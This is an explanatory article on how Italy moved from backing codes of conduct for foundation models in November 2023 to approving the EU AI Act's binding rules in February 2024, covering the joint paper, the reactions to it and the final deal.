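# Italy and the EU AI Act: from self-regulation of foundation models to a vote for binding rules, 2023–2024

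## The AI Act talks and Italy's position before November 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, adopted it in 2024. Late in the negotiations, in November 2023, Italy, France and Germany asked their EU partners to drop the binding rules planned for foundation models, the large models on which products such as ChatGPT are built, and to rely on codes of conduct instead. On 2 February 2024, Italy joined the other 26 governments in approving a text with binding rules for these models. None of the three countries had opposed the AI Act as a whole, so Italy changed its position only on this part of the law.

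The AI Act imposes stricter duties on uses of AI that can do more harm. The Commission proposed four levels of risk, which the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* lists as prohibited, high, limited and minimal. The final text keeps this design. It bans a few practices, such as "social scoring", the rating of people by their behaviour. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and running electricity or water networks. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must put it through a conformity assessment covering data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, according to *Il regolamento UE in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), a dossier from the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of Italy's parliament. Chatbot providers must tell users that they are dealing with a machine, while spam filters and video games carry no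 duties.

### Why foundation models did not fit

That scheme works when a product has a purpose. A tool for sorting CVs has one, and a lawyer can look it up in the list of high-risk uses. A foundation model doesn't. In the definition that the Council used in 2023, which Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, quote, it is a large model, trained on a large amount of data, that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, from writing text to producing images or computer code. A general-purpose AI system is the product downstream: it may combine such a model with ordinary software and a user interface. GPT-4 is a foundation model and ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI system. (The final law has another name for foundation models, "general-purpose AI models".)

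The Commission's draft of 2021 had no provisions for either. It regulated AI by intended use, which, the law firm CMS notes, seemed insufficient once generative AI had taken off. The argument that followed was about where in the production chain the law should apply. Some wanted to regulate only the products that reach the market. Others wanted to cover the whole chain, including the models. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) compares these models to a wholesale component in telecoms. Both camps could claim to be following the risk-based approach. The first could argue that rules for the model are misplaced because risk arises only when somebody puts it to a particular use. The second could argue that a defect in one model can pass into hundreds of products, so it makes little sense to exempt the model's developer and load the duties on the small firms that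 build on it.

The Council's presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the country holding it drafts the compromises. In late 2021, Slovenia added an article that excluded general-purpose AI from the law unless someone sold or used it for a purpose the law covered. France then proposed some duties for general-purpose AI that could be used in high-risk systems. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the Czech presidency proposed the full set of high-risk duties.

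The Council's "general approach", which ministers adopted on 6 December 2022, was more cautious. According to the press release *Council of EU* (2022), some high-risk requirements would extend to general-purpose AI systems, but only through a later implementing act, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The vote was unanimous, with support from Italy's government under Giorgia Meloni, which had taken office that October. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the vote.

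Parliament settled its position half a year later, when chatbots were widely discussed, and went much further. Under the draft that two committees approved in May 2023, developers of foundation models would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, meet design and information requirements, and register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content came from an AI, design their models not to generate illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training. The European Parliament's *AI Act* sets out these duties, which would apply regardless of the model's eventual use. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

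*Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, an analysis from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the new duties positive steps but warned against applying all of them in full to every developer, large or small. Doing so could entrench the leading firms, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Trilogues, ambassadors and votes

Parliament and the Council must agree on an identical text before an EU law of this kind can pass. They negotiate most of it in trilogues, closed meetings in which the Commission also takes part. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, which developed through practice in the 1990s and are now routine. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) counts 973 of them in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. Negotiators work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the emerging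 compromise. Any agreement is provisional until the Council and the full Parliament approve it, and an amendment at that stage would force the two sides to negotiate again. The first trilogue on the AI Act took place on the evening of Parliament's June vote, according to *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

In a trilogue the presidency speaks for all 27 governments, so it has to know what they will accept. It finds out in working groups of national officials and in the committee above them, Coreper, where member states' ambassadors to the EU approve texts before ministers adopt them. One of Coreper's two formations, Coreper I, is made up of the deputy ambassadors, who can negotiate on behalf of their governments, as the Council of the EU's *Coreper I* explains.

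A government can also circulate a non-paper. The Penguin Companion to European Union's *Non-paper* defines this as an informal document, usually without explicit attribution, that tests reactions to an idea without necessarily committing its proposer. The joint paper of November 2023 was a non-paper, although Italy, France and Germany openly signed it.

The Council decides on laws like the AI Act by qualified majority. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, at least 15 of the 27 states must vote in favour, and those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. A blocking minority requires at least four states with more than 35% of the population, so three governments cannot block a law by themselves, even if they represent the Union's three largest economies.

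### The Spanish presidency's tiers

Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023 and had to find a compromise between a Council text that left most of the detail for later and a Parliament text that applied to every foundation model at once. At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, the Commission orally suggested a "two-tier compromise solution". Good practices such as documentation and testing would apply to foundation models in general, and further duties, such as outside audits, would apply to some of them. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) reports this third-hand, from a newsletter that quoted the French outlet Contexte.

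On 17 October Spain circulated its own document, as Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) reported. It had three tiers:

| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties or criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All foundation models | Documentation of the model and its training, results of internal red-teaming, evaluation on benchmarks |
| 2 | "Very capable" foundation models, identified by computing power | Additional duties, including red-teaming by vetted outsiders |
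| 3 | General-purpose AI systems in wide use | Thresholds based on the number of registered business or retail users |

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find out how it fails. The details of the plan come from a statement criticizing it, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The European AI Forum, an industry group, issued the statement on 24 October with three companies, including Aleph Alpha, a German developer of foundation models. They objected mainly to the computing threshold, arguing that the amount of computation used to train a model has no bearing on the risk it poses and that any fixed number would soon be out of date. The objection to a fixed number is fair, but the claim about risk is overstated, since more training computation has generally produced more capable models, even if it is a crude guide to danger.

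Surprisingly, given what came next, the signatories accepted a tiered system and proposed one of their own, with documentation duties for every model. Developers who kept their models closed would also face external red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. So in late October a leading German developer had signed a proposal for legal duties on models, though these differed from Spain's. Google's position was closer to self-regulation. In a non-paper of the same month, Google (2023) described the tiers as a way to align the Council and Parliament, and asked lawmakers to leave the assessment of risks, the tests for which models are covered and the remedies to "voluntary codes or similar fora".

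The trilogue of 24 October made progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*. The negotiators set 6 December for what they hoped would be the last round. Kohn and van Neerven write that a deal on the tiered approach seemed within reach, with Parliament giving up its plan for uniform rules on all foundation models. The strictest duties would have fallen mainly on non-European companies.

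### What Italy had been asking for

The fullest account of Italy's aims is a dossier that the Camera dei deputati's office for EU relations prepared for the chamber's committees. It is dated 5 February 2024, three days after the Coreper vote, and rarely dates individual demands, so it is a better guide to Italy's general position than to how that position changed.

According to the dossier, the government had always favoured common European rules on AI. It wanted them to protect fundamental rights and let Europe keep pace with the United States and China, with obligations and penalties proportionate to risk. Several of its requests would have eased the burden on companies. Italy supported self-assessment, in which firms judge their own AI systems using guidelines or an archive of examples. It wanted duties shared along the supply chain and kept light for small and medium-sized firms. It insisted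 on excluding certain sectors from the law and on better coordination with banking and insurance rules. It also pressed for clear definitions, including one of foundation models, and warned that narrow definitions of general-purpose systems would quickly become outdated.

Italy also sought stricter rules in some areas. It was open to mandatory assessments of a system's effects on fundamental rights, which the European Parliament wanted. It asked for the high-risk list to include AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, and AI used to settle disputes out of court. A government opposed to binding rules on principle would probably not have asked for this. The self-assessment idea in the dossier concerns companies' AI systems and appears alongside support for penalties, although it resembles what the joint paper later proposed for foundation models.

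Three politicians spoke for Italy on AI. Adolfo Urso, the minister of enterprises and "Made in Italy", was responsible for industry and dealt with his French and German counterparts. Alessio Butti, an undersecretary in the prime minister's office, was responsible for technological innovation and the digital transition. Meloni, the prime minister, had announced that AI governance would be a priority of Italy's 2024 G7 presidency, according to Decode39's *Italy strengthens AI efforts with France and Germany*.

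### The Rome meeting of 30 October 2023

Urso hosted Robert Habeck, Germany's vice-chancellor and economy minister, and Bruno Le Maire, France's economy and finance minister, in Rome on 30 October. Industry representatives from the three countries also attended. The three ministers had first met in this format in Berlin in June, to discuss critical raw materials.

Their joint communiqué, reproduced in the Italian Embassy in Paris' *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, is mostly about industrial policy. The ministers welcomed progress towards the AI Act and asked for EU legislation "without unnecessary bureaucracy". They also called for simpler procedures for projects that span several countries and a stronger European venture capital market. At the press conference, Le Maire put American investment in AI over the previous year at 50 billion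 euros, compared with 10 billion for China and 5 billion for the EU, according to an AFP report in The Peninsula, *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly' approach to AI* (2023).

The common text mentions foundation models once, where the ministers backed a European consortium to develop them. It does not cover how the law should treat such models. Habeck came closest to addressing this in his own statement, where he called for "innovation-friendly" regulation that would include general-purpose AI and added that under a risk-based law "rules are established where specific risks arise in application". The joint paper would later be based on the same idea. Urso's statement was vaguer on the law and stressed working "hand-in-hand with industry".

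The Camera dei deputati dossier gives a different agenda for the same day. According to the dossier, the ministers met to find common ground on some of the hardest points of the negotiation, and mainly discussed the regulation of foundation models, the exclusion of law enforcement and national security, and the classification of high-risk systems. The two accounts are compatible, since ministers seldom publish what they have not yet settled. But the dossier was compiled three months later, when it was known that a joint paper had followed, and its only linked source for the meeting is a ministry press release. Habeck's remark gives the dossier's version some support, because it shows that the AI Act and general-purpose AI were discussed in Rome, but it does not show that Urso had by then agreed to oppose the tiers.

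On the same day the G7, to which all three countries belong, published eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Both came out of the "Hiroshima process" that G7 leaders had begun in May. The commitments include reducing risks and misuse, reporting incidents, investing in cybersecurity and labelling AI-generated content. The Commission presented the code as a complement to the AI Act's legally binding rules, according to ANSA's *G7 reaches agreement on AI code of conduct*. Less than three weeks later, Italy, France and Germany cited the G7 principles to support replacing binding rules for foundation models with a code.

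### The tiers meet resistance

Spain, meanwhile, continued drafting, and its text of 5 November required all developers of foundation models to provide technical documentation and proof of copyright compliance. Developers of the most powerful models also faced registration, systemic-risk assessments and audits. Two days later, Spain proposed giving the Commission exclusive powers to investigate and enforce some of these obligations, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The Council and Parliament still disagreed over who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the law itself.

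On 9 or 10 November (accounts differ), governments at a technical meeting opposed any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the session two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said the following week that when he left the room he would have given the law at most a 10% chance. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports his remark, attributes the resistance to two member states, and names France and Germany as its leaders.

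Italy's position in these days is harder to establish. Mangin's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, written just before a technical meeting on 14 November, refers to "several Member States, including France and Germany". At the end of the month, Kohn and van Neerven wrote that Germany and France rejected comprehensive regulation with Italy's support. The clearest statement about Italy is in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, a report on the joint paper of 18 November, which says that all three governments had already distanced themselves from the Spanish approach "in recent weeks". Italy therefore seems to have opposed the tiers before it signed anything, but with France and Germany in the lead. Mangin records the opponents' objection, which Habeck had hinted at in Rome, that the law should regulate AI systems according to the risk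 they pose and should not regulate the underlying models.

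## The joint paper of November 2023: what it proposed and how it was received

On Saturday 18 November 2023 the three governments put their objection in writing. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* fills about two pages and opens with support for the law. The governments wrote that they had welcomed the Commission's proposal from the beginning, and they praised Spain for looking for a compromise. Then they rejected the core of that compromise, declaring themselves "opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation models". (Spain's third tier concerned systems, which leaves two for models.)

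They argued, as opponents of the tiers had earlier in the month, that the risks lie in applications of AI, so binding rules should cover general-purpose AI systems but not the underlying models. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, explained that in practice the law would apply to ChatGPT but not to GPT-4.

Agence Europe called the paper a U-turn, which slightly overstates the change. The Council text that all three countries had approved in December 2022 covered general-purpose systems but postponed the details, and the three had resisted Spain's proposed tiers for weeks. Still, the paper turned opposition in working groups into a signed position of the Union's three largest economies. A Parliament official told Euractiv (2023), "This is a declaration of war."

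### Model cards and codes of conduct

The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. The codes could follow the G7 principles of 30 October and the approach of Article 69 of the draft AI Act, which encouraged voluntary codes for AI systems outside the high-risk category.

The one compulsory element would be a model card, which developers would have to write and make available for each foundation model. It would explain how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The governments listed examples of what developers already disclosed: the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size), the intended use and potential limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. Cards would follow "best practices within the developers community", so developers would largely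 set their own standard.

This is close to the first of Spain's tiers, which also asked for documentation and red-teaming results. The three governments and Spain disagreed more about enforcement, and about whether the most capable models needed further checks by outsiders, than about what every developer should disclose.

### What would happen to an incomplete card

Suppose a company in Milan releases a foundation model. Its model card gives the number of parameters and the intended use but omits the bias studies and red-teaming results.

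The company had to publish a card. It is harder to say whether this one is good enough, because the governments wanted cards to address "some level of transparency and security" but did not define the level. That would depend on the code of conduct, perhaps with guidelines from a new AI governance body.

Somebody then has to notice the gap. The governance body "could check the application of model cards", but the governments did not require it to. If it doesn't check, the scheme relies on other companies, which would get an easy way to report breaches. A small firm in Bari that builds on the Milan model might report one, but it would be reporting its own supplier. The governments mentioned no such channel for researchers or the public.

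After a suspected violation is reported, the authority should publish it. Publication is the only immediate pressure in the scheme, and it could hurt a company that sells to banks or hospitals. It could also be unfair, because the governments did not provide for a hearing first. But the Milan company would pay no fine, and the governments gave nobody the power to make it complete its model card or withdraw the model.

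Sanctions would come much later, if at all. First, developers would have to breach the transparency requirements repeatedly during an observation period, whose length the governments left open, and fail to correct the breaches after others had reported them. After an analysis and an impact assessment, a sanction system "could" then be set up. The Milan company would probably escape even that, because new penalties do not normally apply to past conduct. Only transparency breaches count, so a developer could publish a complete and honest card describing serious security weaknesses without triggering this process.

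The joint paper would therefore make publishing a card compulsory but, at least for the first years, would not enforce what the card contains. The firm in Bari, by contrast, would face the AI Act's high-risk duties, with penalties, if it sold a tool for sorting CVs.

It is also unclear whether the commitments would be "mandatory" for every provider. Euronews' *EU AI Act*, a Reuters report on the paper, describes them as voluntary but binding on the large and small providers that sign up. On that reading, the Milan company could decline to sign. The demand for a card for "each foundation model" suggests that no provider could opt out, but the governments did not specify which legal text would impose this requirement. If the AI Act did, the law would contain a rule for models after all.

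### The case for leaving models to codes

The argument that risk comes from how a model is used has some force. The same model can write a birthday poem and screen job applicants, and only the second task can deprive somebody of a job. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe could compete with the world's leaders in AI only if it limited its rules to applications.

But a bias that a model picks up in training can spread to every product built on it. The three governments partly conceded this by asking for bias studies and red-teaming, both of which test models. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, rejected the related claim that no other product faces rules at the level of the model. It pointed out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, which makes those models products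 in their own right.

The governments also objected to "un-tested norms". Parliament had added its duties for foundation models two years after the Commission's proposal, so the Commission had not assessed their costs at the start. This is a reasonable complaint about procedure but a weak reason to prefer codes of conduct, which were also untested. The G7 code was 19 days old when the three governments circulated their paper.

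There was also concern for European developers. Cédric O, a co-founder of the French developer Mistral and a former digital minister, warned that the AI Act could kill the company. According to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, O argued that rules on developing models would burden European start-ups with administrative work they didn't have the resources to do. His argument is stronger against Parliament's uniform duties than against Spain's tiers, whose heaviest duties would have fallen mainly on American companies.

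According to Reuters, the three governments reasoned that if the rules bound only the major providers, customers might trust the smaller European ones less. The joint paper contains no such passage, so Reuters may have taken the argument from officials or from another version. The worry is plausible, but addressing it does not require abolishing the tiers, since a small developer that wanted customers' trust could volunteer for the stricter duties.

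Much of industry wanted light rules too. The French and German business federations, Medef and BDI, wrote to legislators that developers of foundation models should face only basic transparency obligations. They also feared that disclosing how developers used protected training data would expose trade secrets, according to Don't Spy EU's *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act*. Six technology associations argued that rules should focus on how AI is used, in a statement of 27 November published by one of them, DOT Europe (2023). They doubted that labels such as "highly capable" or "high impact" reflected a product's actual risk, and complained that late additions on copyright had been made without an impact assessment.

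The six associations nevertheless wanted the AI Act itself to set up a mechanism for foundation model developers to share information about their models' capabilities and limitations with the companies that deploy them. The joint paper left this to codes of conduct. The associations recognised that without such a mechanism, those companies would struggle to comply with their own duties.

### The firms downstream

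Italian researchers based their whole case on that problem. On 26 November, AIxIA, the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence, issued an open letter with seven other bodies and the FAIR foundation, which belongs to a publicly funded national research programme. More than a hundred researchers signed *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* (2023), including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best known in the field.

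Their argument was economic. Large companies from outside Europe make most of these models, and thousands of smaller European firms build products on them. Without rules for the model, the small firm is solely responsible for complying with the AI Act, although it has no control over the component that matters most. The firm in Bari has to show that its CV tool is accurate and robust, but it can only test the outputs and cannot see what went into the model. The scientists concluded that "lean but certain" rules for the models would protect European industry.

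The three governments were aware of the difficulty and wrote that the codes would ensure the necessary "flow of information in the value chain". A good model card would help the firm in Bari, but if the card was bad, the firm could do little throughout the observation period except report its supplier or switch to another.

The letter also has weaknesses. The scientists wrote that experience had amply shown voluntary codes and model cards to be insufficient, but they gave no example. Rules for model developers cost money too, which developers may recover by raising prices. Still, one developer would spend less documenting a model properly than hundreds of customers would spend investigating it separately, which makes the scientists' argument the strongest of those against the joint paper. It is also the hardest for Italy's government to dismiss, because Italy had wanted duties shared along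 the supply chain and kept light for small firms.

The scientists tactfully asked the government to "continue" working for clear rules on generative models, eight days after it had proposed to leave them out.

### Three more appeals

On the same day, the AI4People Institute, a Brussels body that works on AI ethics, wrote to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz. In the institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and institute president Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini asked who would monitor the codes, how, and with what accountability. They warned that separate codes for each company or sector would produce a patchwork of standards, and that the scheme would reward companies that took the risk of investing little in their codes.

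The joint paper partly answers this by providing for a governance body and suggesting European standards, which could keep the codes consistent. Floridi and Baracchi Bonvicini's objection about uncertainty was stronger. The three governments had called legal certainty and predictability "of utmost importance", yet under their plan a developer could not know whether fines would ever be introduced, for what, or how large they would be. The letter also asks for approval of the AI Act "in its original form", but the original 2021 draft had no rules for foundation models. The signatories presumably meant Parliament's version, which Baracchi Bonvicini explicitly defended in *The fight for the AI Act*. He added that the European Digital SME Alliance, with 45,000 business members, also wanted the models regulated. Businesses were therefore divided, and a company's place in the production chain seems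 to have mattered more than its nationality.

Don't Spy EU, a digital-rights campaign, wrote to Italy's government, parliament and representatives in Brussels, together with The Good Lobby, Privacy Network, StraLI, Period Think Tank and Gender & Policy Insights. The groups wanted Italy to drop the proposal. They asked why it should side with two countries that were protecting their own companies, when Italy's many open-source software firms had different needs. They did not show that binding rules would help those firms, some of which might have had to meet the rules' requirements for developers.

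Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy that technology companies had promoted for years to avoid accountability. Her examples, reported in ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), were mass surveillance, policing, welfare and border control. These are serious, but they are all uses of AI, and the joint paper left regulation of uses in place. Her warning about a handful of companies setting the terms of the law is more relevant to the dispute.

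### Parliament's answer

Parliament's negotiators raised similar objections. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the centre-left Democratic Party and one of the two MEPs in charge of the AI Act, told Briganti (2023), in *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules*, that the proposal contained "no incentive to respect self-imposed rules". He pointed to OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before the joint paper circulated and took him back within days. The episode showed how unstable a leading developer's governance could be, but not that OpenAI had broken any commitment. Benifei's claim also ignores the threat of bad publicity, although that threat is weak against a supplier that customers cannot easily replace.

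Axel Voss, quoted by Meyer, argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, and that Parliament was already asking for these.

According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, Parliament's negotiators would accept a code if the law also contained basic duties for all developers, such as supplying technical information, and binding rules for models with systemic risk. Those rules would cover cybersecurity, evaluation and testing, and environmental impact. A future AI Office could examine the documentation, and models used in basic research could be exempt from the law.

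At a technical meeting on 27 November, nine days after the three governments' paper, the Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Spain had written the tiers that the paper opposed, but it was now defending the three governments' position. The Commission, meanwhile, had drafted a compromise that would at least require developers of particularly powerful models to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer thought this far weaker than what Parliament wanted.

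### Why Italy signed

No official Italian reason for signing is on record. Reuters quoted two members of the German government on the joint paper but nobody from the Italian government. Observers did offer explanations for Germany and France. Meyer noted that the German government championed Aleph Alpha, which was funded by SAP and Bosch, and that O, who led Mistral's lobbying, was a close ally of Macron. He gave no motive for Italy.

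Adolfo Urso's statements that month make the signature more puzzling. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, about two weeks before the joint paper, he called for "binding rules on complex systems", with prior analysis of risks and clear responsibilities for everyone involved. Business24 also quotes him as praising the G7 code as a step in the right direction. The joint paper wanted binding rules for systems too, so his call could be consistent with it. But he cited as an example President Biden's new executive order, which required developers to share test results with the authorities. He also recalled that complex systems had shown abilities that surprised their developers. If a model can do things its developer did not foresee, rules based only on its intended use will miss some of the risk.

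There is no known remark by Alessio Butti on the November joint paper. He and Urso did comment on the December deal, and ANSA's *AI agreement significant step forward say Urso, Butti* (2023) reports that they called for balance.

Protecting a national champion is the least convincing explanation, because Italy had no equivalent of Mistral or Aleph Alpha. What it had in 2023 was mostly academic. At Sapienza University in Rome, Rodolà and Silvestri (2023) had helped to build Fauno, an open-source conversational model for Italian. Larger projects came afterwards:

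| Developer | Project | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Fastweb, a telecoms company | A national language model, to be trained on a new supercomputer with 248 Nvidia processors | Announced 11 December 2023 |
| Sapienza, within FAIR | Minerva, a family of models trained from scratch for Italian | Released in 2024 |
| iGenius, a software company, with the computing centre Cineca | Italia 9B, an open-source model with 9 billion parameters | Released 6 June 2024 |

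Fastweb must have planned its purchase before the joint paper appeared (Fastweb, 2023). The government may have known of such plans, but nothing shows that they influenced its decision. Sapienza NLP's *AI made in Italy* describes Minerva as the first model family of its kind, and iGenius' *Introducing Italia* (2024) came later still. Roberto Navigli, who led the Minerva project, signed the scientists' letter, so at least one person building an Italian foundation model wanted the rules that his government opposed.

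A second possible motive is concern for small companies. Espansione TV's *Tajani in prima linea per l'Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) reported that in October the foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, had spoken of Italy's more than 4 million small and medium-sized firms and of "dynamic" regulation of frontier technologies. According to Decode39, the Rome communiqué also asked for a "simple and predictable regulatory environment, particularly for SMEs". This concern fits the joint paper's tone better than its content, since most of these firms would use foundation models rather than develop them, and the scientists had explained why such firms might gain from rules on model developers.

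The remaining explanation is diplomatic, and it has better circumstantial evidence. Euractiv described France as leading the opposition and gaining German and Italian support, and Briganti called the issue dear to Macron in particular. The joint paper's English also offers a small hint of French drafting. The paper opposed "instoring" norms, a verb that looks like the French *instaurer*, although Italian has *instaurare*. Four days after the paper circulated, the Italian Government announced that Meloni and Scholz had signed a plan in Berlin for closer cooperation, with a chapter on the economy and innovation. Reuters reported that AI was on the agenda of those talks.

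Italy's support mattered because France and Germany together hold about 34% of the EU's population, just under the share needed for a blocking minority. With Italy the figure rises to about 47%, and the three countries would have needed only one more member state, of any size, to stop the law.

Urso's later account also makes it likely that Italy joined a French initiative because it suited Italy's general preference for light rules. Speaking to a Senate committee in May 2024, he named two key stages in his ministry's work on the AI Act, the Bletchley summit and the Rome meeting with Habeck and Le Maire, but did not mention the joint paper among them. In the transcript, Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico n. 12* (2024), he credits both meetings with helping to shape the regulatory approach for European companies and adds that Italy had been a protagonist. He evidently valued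 Italy's place beside France and Germany, but he did not tell the senators why Italy had signed, so its motive remains an inference.

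## From the December deal to the vote of 2 February 2024: why Italy accepted binding rules

The last round of talks opened on 6 December 2023. According to Bertuzzi (2024), who covered the law for Euractiv, negotiators settled the rules for foundation models after 22 hours, then took a break because they were still far apart on police use of AI. They reached a full deal late on 8 December.

On foundation models, the deal came close to the tiers that Spain had proposed in October. Genna and the Camera dei deputati dossier set out the terms, which differ from the joint paper on almost every point:

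| Point | Joint paper, November 2023 | December deal |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for all models | A model card, under a code of conduct | Technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office and for companies that build on the model; a copyright policy; a public summary of the training content |
| Stricter duties | None; the three governments opposed a second tier | For models with systemic risk: evaluation and red-teaming, reduction of risks, reports of serious incidents, cybersecurity, information on energy use |
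| Threshold | None | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations of training computation |
| Role of codes | In place of binding rules | Codes of practice, by which developers can show that they meet binding duties |
| Open-source models | A card for "each foundation model" | Exempt from most duties, unless they pose systemic risk |
| Fines | None at first | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

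Italy lost the main argument, because the duties are in the law. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, investigate reports and ask developers to fix problems. If the company in Milan left something required out of its documentation, the authorities could act on the first breach, and the firm in Bari would have a legal claim to the information it needs. Once a developer's turnover passes €500 million, the percentage sets the maximum fine, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million.

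The threshold was also lower than the governments had wanted. According to the dossier, the Council's mandate was 10^26 operations, ten times the final figure of 10^25, while Parliament had initially wanted a number below 10^25. The Commission believed that 10^25 would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, so the Council's figure might have covered no model then on the market. The threshold is only a presumption, which the Commission can set aside in either direction, and Genna thinks this discretion is wide enough to amount to industrial policy.

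These rules posed little threat to Italian developers. iGenius' Italia 9B, for example, had 9 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word) of training text. To reach the threshold of 10^25 operations, iGenius would have needed about 185 trillion tokens, many times what developers were using. The open-source exemption was worth more to such a company than the codes of conduct its government had asked for. However, Genna points out that when a loose community builds an open model, it can be hard to say who has to comply.

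The rules kept codes, but gave them a different role. Until European standards exist, a developer that follows a code of practice is presumed to comply with the law. The basic documentation duties resemble the joint paper's model cards, but are enforceable. Genna considers these duties reasonable and no serious obstacle to developing models. He is less sure about the stricter ones, because much depends on how the Commission applies them.

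Italy's older requests fared better than the joint paper. Italy had wanted duties shared along the supply chain, and model developers must now inform the companies downstream. It had also wanted AI used in the administration of justice to be listed as high-risk, and the final list includes it. Italy had supported self-assessment by companies, and *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) reports that the final text lets companies judge for themselves whether some products are high-risk. Parliament's legal service criticised that provision for leaving companies too much discretion. Other governments wanted some of the same things, so these results do not measure Italy's influence, but they gave Rome reasons to like the text as a whole.

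### A welcome, then a request to see the text

Adolfo Urso and Alessio Butti welcomed the deal on 9 December as "a significant step" for AI in Italy and the EU, but said Italy would "reiterate the need for a simple and clear regulatory framework" when governments gave their final approval, according to ANSA. This left them some room to ask for changes. A longer version of their statement, in Decode39's *Rome welcomes AI Act, vows to push for human-centric regulation*, also mentions investment and member states' right to safeguard the national interest. They did not explain how the deal fitted with what Italy had signed three weeks earlier.

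Spain and the Commission then presented the deal to the ambassadors in Coreper. According to unnamed sources cited in ANSA's *6 EU states including Italy put brakes on AI rules* (2023), Italy, France, Germany, Poland, Hungary and Finland replied that they needed to see the text before deciding how much work remained. The article lists the delicate points as the military exemption, general-purpose AI, the exceptions for police, and the Commission's dominant role in enforcement, but it does not link them to particular countries, so Italy's specific concern is unknown.

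The headline makes the request sound more hostile than it was, since asking to see a text does not imply opposing it. There was no finished text in December, because officials needed more than a month to turn the political agreement into legal wording. The Council of the EU's *Summary record* (2024) for 15 December, almost certainly the meeting in question, mentions only a briefing by the presidency on the AI Act. There was no vote, and no government attached a statement on it. That doesn't contradict ANSA, because such records rarely include what ambassadors say during a briefing.

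### Belgium keeps the text closed

Belgium took over the Council presidency in January 2024 and presented the final version at a technical meeting on 24 January. According to Bertuzzi, most member states kept their reservations because they had not had time to study it. Italy's caution was therefore typical at that stage.

France tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and to gather enough opposition to win concessions or reject the deal. Genna writes that some governments discussed sending the text back to the trilogue, which would have been an extraordinary step after a political agreement. Belgium refused to make significant changes that might endanger the agreement with Parliament, and gave governments what Bertuzzi calls a "take-it-or-leave-it" choice. The negotiators had already settled the operative articles, so governments could influence little beyond the preamble.

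Italy's role in this is unclear. Mangin, in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*, names Paris and Berlin, but not Rome, as the capitals that wanted to return to general-purpose AI. IAPP includes Italy, along with France, Germany and Austria, among the governments with reported reservations in January. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* says Italy "had also expressed fears" but does not explain what they were.

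Germany gave way on 30 January, when Volker Wissing, its digital minister, dropped his opposition after finding himself isolated within the governing coalition. According to IAPP, his spokesman presented this as a compromise and said that Germany had asked the Commission to clarify that the law did not apply to AI in medical devices. The Commission offered less than that. Its *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work and cooperation* (2024) promised a group of national experts to help avoid duplicate procedures for medical devices and machinery, but did not exempt either.

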